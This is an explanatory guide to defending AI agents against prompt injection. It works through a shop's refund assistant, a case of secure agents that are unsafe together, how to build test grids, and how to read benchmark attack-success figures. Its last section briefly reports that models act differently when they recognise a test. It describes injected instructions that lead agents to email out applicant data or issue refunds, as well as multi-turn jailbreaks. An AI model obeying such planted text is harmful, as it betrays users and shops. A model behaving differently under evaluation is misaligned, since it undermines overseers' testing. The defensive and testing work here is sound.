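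The interpreter's labels can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a manager. If the email doesn't, the value stays "no" and can keep its trusted label, even though the email determined it. A program's behaviour can leak information too. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program takes a secret number and contacts a server that many times, so anyone who can read the server's log learns the number.

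*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. The check treats a value as untrusted if its trustworthiness can't be determined in advance. It can catch a forbidden step before the agent has done anything, but it may also reject a harmless plan.

### Secure agents that are unsafe together

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A user asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database, a coordinating agent summarised them, and a third sent the message. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address.

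The database agent and the coordinator followed their original programs, but the coordinator included the summary, with its hidden instruction, in its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treats its user's requests as trusted instructions, and its user was the coordinator. The model therefore wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker's address.

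The researchers prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if one tool returns untrusted text and each agent is protected only separately. They propose giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's result, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection and none with the two channels. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so this was not a severe test for the newest models.

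The shop could create the same problem by adding a second assistant that reads the staff summaries and books couriers. A sentence from a fraudster's email could end up in a summary, and the courier assistant would treat it as an instruction from the shop. OpenAI therefore recommends testing tools together as well as individually, and reviewing a connection again when an update adds new capabilities.

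### Redesigning the shop's assistant

The shop can't simply install CaMeL, because CaMeL trusts the user's request, and here the user would be whoever sent the email. CapLite's rule has the same problem, since a fraudster can type an order number and an amount. ROPE, a defence described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), also accepts sensitive values from an authoritative record. For refunds, that record is the shop's order database, and the shop should accept sensitive values only from there.

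The shop handles the same few kinds of request every day, so its developer can write the plan once as ordinary code. A model without tools reads each email and returns an order number and a request type chosen from a short list, and code decides what happens next. Another model writes the reply, using the email, the shop's policy and, if the sender's address matches an order, that customer's order details. Replies that contain order details go to the address stored with the order, so a fraudster who forges a customer's address doesn't receive them.

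| Action | Who can start it | Where the details come from | Approval | How staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to £50 | A customer who signs in to the account that placed the order | The order database, including the price and the original payment card | None if the policy allows the refund | Cancel it during a 24-hour delay |
| Larger refund | The same customer | The order database | A member of staff | Cancel it during the delay |
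| Reply | Anyone who emails the shop | The email, the policy and the recipient's own orders | None | Send a correction |
| Customer note | The order software, after a refund or return | Fixed fields in the order database | None | Delete it by case number |
| Change to the returns policy | Staff | The new text | A second member of staff | Restore the old version |

The payment software enforces the limits and caps total automatic refunds per day, so a fraudster with many small orders can't empty the account. For each case, the shop logs the email, the fields the model extracted, the rule the code applied, the name of anyone who approved the action, and the result. Staff also need a switch that stops automatic refunds and a way to cancel the software's access key. OpenAI treats these as separate steps because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel a key it has already passed to another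 service.

The fraudster's email about chairs, which includes a false notice that the owner has approved a refund for a table, now has a different effect. Suppose he bought the table 14 months ago and the returns period is 30 days.

| Stage | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | One model reads it together with the shop's instructions and can use the refund tool | A model without tools reads it and fills in two fields |
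| Effect of the false notice | The model requests a refund | The model may wrongly report that the customer wants a refund |
| Next step | The payment software accepts the request | Code sends a link to the returns page, where the fraudster has to sign in |
| Money | The shop pays for the table | The payment software finds that the order is too old and refuses |
| Record | A summary mentions an approved refund | The log shows the email, the wrong field and the refusal |

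The fraudster might still get the model that writes replies to claim that a refund is on its way. The shop can prevent most of this by using fixed sentences for anything about refunds, though this makes the replies stiffer. The model could still write something embarrassing that he posts online. He could also falsely report that a new table arrived broken, as he could when people answered every email.

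Honest customers lose some convenience because they have to sign in, and anyone with a good reason for a late return has to wait for a staff member to review the request. A shop with few refunds might reasonably have staff handle all of them and use the assistant only for questions.

### What human approval can catch

A person who reviews actions before they run can notice things that no rule covers, such as five large refunds to one address in a week. Approving an action is also easy when the user has just asked for it and can check it on a screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a vigilant user of an email assistant could stop many attacks by checking actions like this.

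However, people get tired and approve requests without reading them. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, and Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Even careful people can approve an attack that they can't see. An email may contain secret data in invisible characters, and a coding agent can add a reference to a malicious package that the programmer installs later. Claude in Chrome's permission requests have the same problem because they don't name the button to be clicked. These arguments and individual cases don't show how often approval fails.

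People who are asked to approve fewer requests should give each one more attention. Tallam and Miller propose no confirmation for reading harmless data, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and stronger checks for payments and outgoing email. At the shop, if refunds under £50 need no approval and make up nine in ten of all refunds, staff have to consider only one in ten.

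OpenAI recommends showing the approver the proposed effect, what it will change and where any data or money will go. The shop's approval page should take the price, delivery date and earlier refunds from the order database. If it showed only the assistant's summary, a fraudster who had deceived the assistant could deceive the employee with the same text.

Requiring approval for actions also doesn't protect data the agent has already read. An employee might correctly reject a refund while the assistant sends another customer's address in a reply that needs no approval. The limit on which orders the assistant can see has to prevent that leak.

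## Testing whether known entry points are defended

The furniture shop's redesigned assistant should refuse the fraudster's refund. To find out whether the software works as designed, the developer has to decide which attacks to try and then run them.

### From an inventory to a test plan

The developer can turn the inventory of entry points into a grid, with one row for each entry point and one column for each technique. Each cell holds the tests that use that technique at that entry point. After a week of work, the shop's grid might look like this:

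| Entry point | Hidden instructions | False facts | Disguised text | Costly requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming emails | 30 tests | 10 tests | 10 tests | None yet |
| Delivery notes | 10 tests | 5 tests | None yet | Blocked: 200-character limit |
| Shop documents | 10 tests | 5 tests | None yet | None yet |
| Customer notes | Blocked: fixed fields | Blocked: fixed fields | Blocked: fixed fields | Blocked: fixed fields |

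The cells marked "none yet" are the most useful part of the grid because they show what hasn't been tested. This developer wrote plenty of tests for hidden instructions, a well-known attack, but none for emails that run up the bill. A cell marked "blocked" is a claim about the shop's software, so it needs a test too. For example, the developer could try to save a sentence in a customer note and check that the order software rejects it. The downloaded model and the training examples need a separate grid, with columns such as altered files and planted triggers.

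Each test needs planted text, an outcome that must not happen, and a check that doesn't rely on a language model. To test delivery notes, the developer creates a fake order from 14 months ago, hides an instruction in its note, and sends an email asking about delivery. A short program then checks that no money has moved and that the customer got an answer. The tests also need to include emails from honest customers, some of whom are owed a refund.

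The tests should run on a copy of the system that starts fresh each time. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team tests its browsing agent on thousands of simulated websites, where it can click and type without affecting anyone. The shop needs only a test mailbox, a database of invented customers and a payment tool that moves no money. It should rerun all the tests whenever the model, a prompt or a tool changes.

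### What public benchmarks cover

Researchers' tests have gaps like the shop's. In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues audited the field using 932 papers, in which a language model found 6,366 mentions of attacks. Merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks, which were sorted into 507 categories. The researchers added 106 of these categories, such as an injection in a calendar invitation, by reasoning about what an attacker could do. No paper in the collection mentioned those 106.

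Duplicates were common because researchers name attacks inconsistently. GCG, a program that searches for strings that make a model comply, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. A tester who picks attacks by name could easily test the same one several times and think the tests are varied.

The audit's grid has a row for each of four attacker aims and a column for each of six defences that an attack can bypass. Each number below is the count of categories in that cell. An asterisk marks a cell that at least one of three main benchmarks tests, even if only partly.

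| Aim | Ranking of instructions | Safety training (persuasion) | Input filters (disguise) | Text-only safety (images, audio) | Trust boundaries (indirect injection) | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break safety rules | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

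The three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, covers four cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, both cover the same other two cells, so Iyer and colleagues' claim that the three benchmarks have no cells in common is true only for HarmBench. Three more jailbreak benchmarks add no new cells. None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption.

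The 25% figure weights rare and common attack types equally. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 categories, so coverage by category is about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of categories in a cell reflects what researchers like to study. That is reasonable, but 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of real attacks go untested, since nobody knows how real attacks are spread across the grid.

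An empty cell can also result from how researchers sort the attacks. The grid has no categories for stealing information through indirect injection, yet two benchmarks test for it, and EchoLeak did it to Microsoft's Copilot. Each category gets only one cell, so the researchers probably counted such attacks under hijacked tools. They also left out spoofing and repudiation, two of the six STRIDE threats, as irrelevant to attacks on a model in use, but both matter to a shop that gets emails from people pretending to be customers.

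The gap in testing for service disruption is easier to confirm, because anyone can read what the six benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues suggest that a service disruption benchmark should record the tokens, time and cost of each request, and state how many requests the attacker may send. The shop could start to fill its own empty column by sending emails with contradictory order numbers and recording the tokens, time and cost of each reply.

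The audit covers only attacks on models in use and leaves out poisoning and backdoors. A language model did most of the sorting. People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 92% of them, but a second model chose the same cell for only 80.5%. The researchers matched the benchmarks to the grid by hand, so the main finding depends less on the language model than the category counts do. They work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that benefits when customers worry about untested attacks.

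### One attempt or many

To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know several things about the test:

- whether the rate counts attempts or test cases
- how many attempts the attacker had
- which surface the test used, such as code, web pages or a computer screen
- which safeguards were on
- whether the attacks were fixed or adapted to the target

The number of attempts is the easiest to reason about. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

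1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Developers publish such rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a rate of 0.2% for one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the card reports 2.0%. Other models show the same pattern. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder.

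| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Rounding explains part of the gap for Opus 5. The true rate for one attempt could be as low as 0.15%, which predicts 2.2%. The rest probably comes from differences between scenarios, since extra attempts often go to scenarios the attacker has already beaten or will never beat.

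An extreme case shows how large this effect can be. If every success against Opus 5 came from one of the benchmark's 28 scenarios, a single attempt at that scenario would succeed 5.6% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 58% of the time. Averaged over all 28 scenarios, the 15-attempt success rate would be 2.1%, almost exactly the reported figure. The real successes were probably more spread out.

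The shop's one assistant could resemble the weak scenario or one of the other 27, so a low average across someone else's scenarios can't replace a test of the shop's own system.

### The same model on different surfaces

Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced, resisted attacks far better in a coding environment than when it worked through a computer screen, so an average of the two results would not describe either use accurately. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's later results, reports that attacks on the same model succeeded in 80.4% of browser scenarios without safeguards and 7.4% with them.

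Anthropic's system card for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for three surfaces. The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Scenarios beaten | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
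| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Coding is the weakest surface here, but Fable 5.1 did worst on screen-based tasks in Gray Swan's benchmark, which the same card reports. The coding test used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios, while the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so a model's weakest surface can depend on the attacker.

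Most of the trouble with coding came from another safeguard, Fable 5.1's filter against misuse for hacking, which sends the requests it blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself. The older model answered the other 95%, and every successful attack was against it. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted those requests, because the filter may have sent the more dangerous ones to the older model. Customers get both models, so the combined figure is the one that matters to them.

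Results of zero are easy to misread. When Claude Opus 5 came through 129 browser scenarios without a single failure, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put that possibility in its headline. The article does explain that the result holds only with the safeguards on, and that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without them. Chance matters too. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time:

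(1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05

A clean result on 129 scenarios is therefore weak evidence against a failure rate of 1% or 2%. It also applies only to scenarios and attacks like the ones in the test.

### Stronger attackers and longer conversations

Gray Swan's Shade, the automated attacker in the coding test, succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. The new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model and beat all 40 scenarios.

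Against Fable 5.1, the new version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them. But the number of scenarios it beat fell only from 38 to 36, because 200 attempts were still enough to succeed in almost every scenario. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. A fraudster can't practise on the shop's assistant unnoticed, but could build a similar one from the same model to practise on.

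An attack that fails in one message may succeed over several. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco compared single messages with whole conversations on 15 models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% in conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1% to 73.3%. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so a ranking based on single messages is a poor guide to how models compare in conversation. Many of these attacks seem to be jailbreaks in which a user tries to talk the model out of a refusal. The shop's closest equivalent is a customer who keeps replying to the assistant's emails, and the test plan should include some of those exchanges.

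Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Testers can also get the settings wrong. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier "without thinking" runs on Claude 5 models had allowed the models to reason.

Some testers report how much it costs to find an attack. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test of 1,500 combinations of known jailbreaks on four companies' models. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one by this method would cost more than $14,200, though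 a cleverer method might cost less.

Cost is a convenient measure because the shop can compare it with what a fraudster could gain. If an attack on the shop's assistant cost $278 to find, a fraudster who got an automatic refund of at most £50 would lose money unless the attack worked repeatedly or at other shops.

### Comparing developers

Most published comparisons between developers favour some over others. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards, while competitors' models ran through their public services, which may have had some. This could make the competitors look better than they are. But many of the attacks were tailored to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they came from a competition in which people had practised on it. In the later card, Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the screen-based tasks, where Fable 5.1 had most of its failures.

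The benchmark also changes. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 in its own card, but 4.8% of the time in Fable 5.1's card. In between, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the later test let the older model answer blocked requests. In that later test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

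A developer's own test can give a very different impression of a model's defenses than an outside test does. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test of direct injections, but on Gray Swan's indirect injections, the attack success rate for 15 attempts barely fell, from 20.8% to 20.0%. Both results can be correct, because the benefit of OpenAI's training may not have carried over to text from other people's documents.

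The most recent comparison comes from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. Models with downloadable weights did much worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This difference matters to the shop because it downloaded its model.

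Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes. Security vendors also publish benchmarks, and their claims need checking. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach*, which tests agents on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The tracker also shows successful attacks on that model, at a rate of 2.5%, although PromptArmor may have written its claim before the tracker appeared.

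### What a clean result cannot rule out

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Google tries to avoid the problem by letting its agent visit ordinary web addresses and secretly redirecting it to simulated sites. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by giving its invented customers believable names and problems.

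The grid also leaves out any entry point the developer didn't think of. The shop's plan has tests for emails, but the developer may have thought only of the message body. The sender's display name, the subject line and the names of attached files may all reach the model, and a stranger chooses each of them. The developer can find such omissions by saving the complete context window for a few dozen real emails and tracing every piece of text to its author. Outsiders who haven't seen the developer's list can also help, because they don't share the developer's assumptions.

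Finally, attackers can make more attempts than testers. Suppose one hostile email in 10,000 gets past the shop's defences. A test with 200 such emails has a 2% chance of finding the weakness. A criminal who sends 10,000 of them across many shops that use the same assistant has a 63% chance of at least one success.
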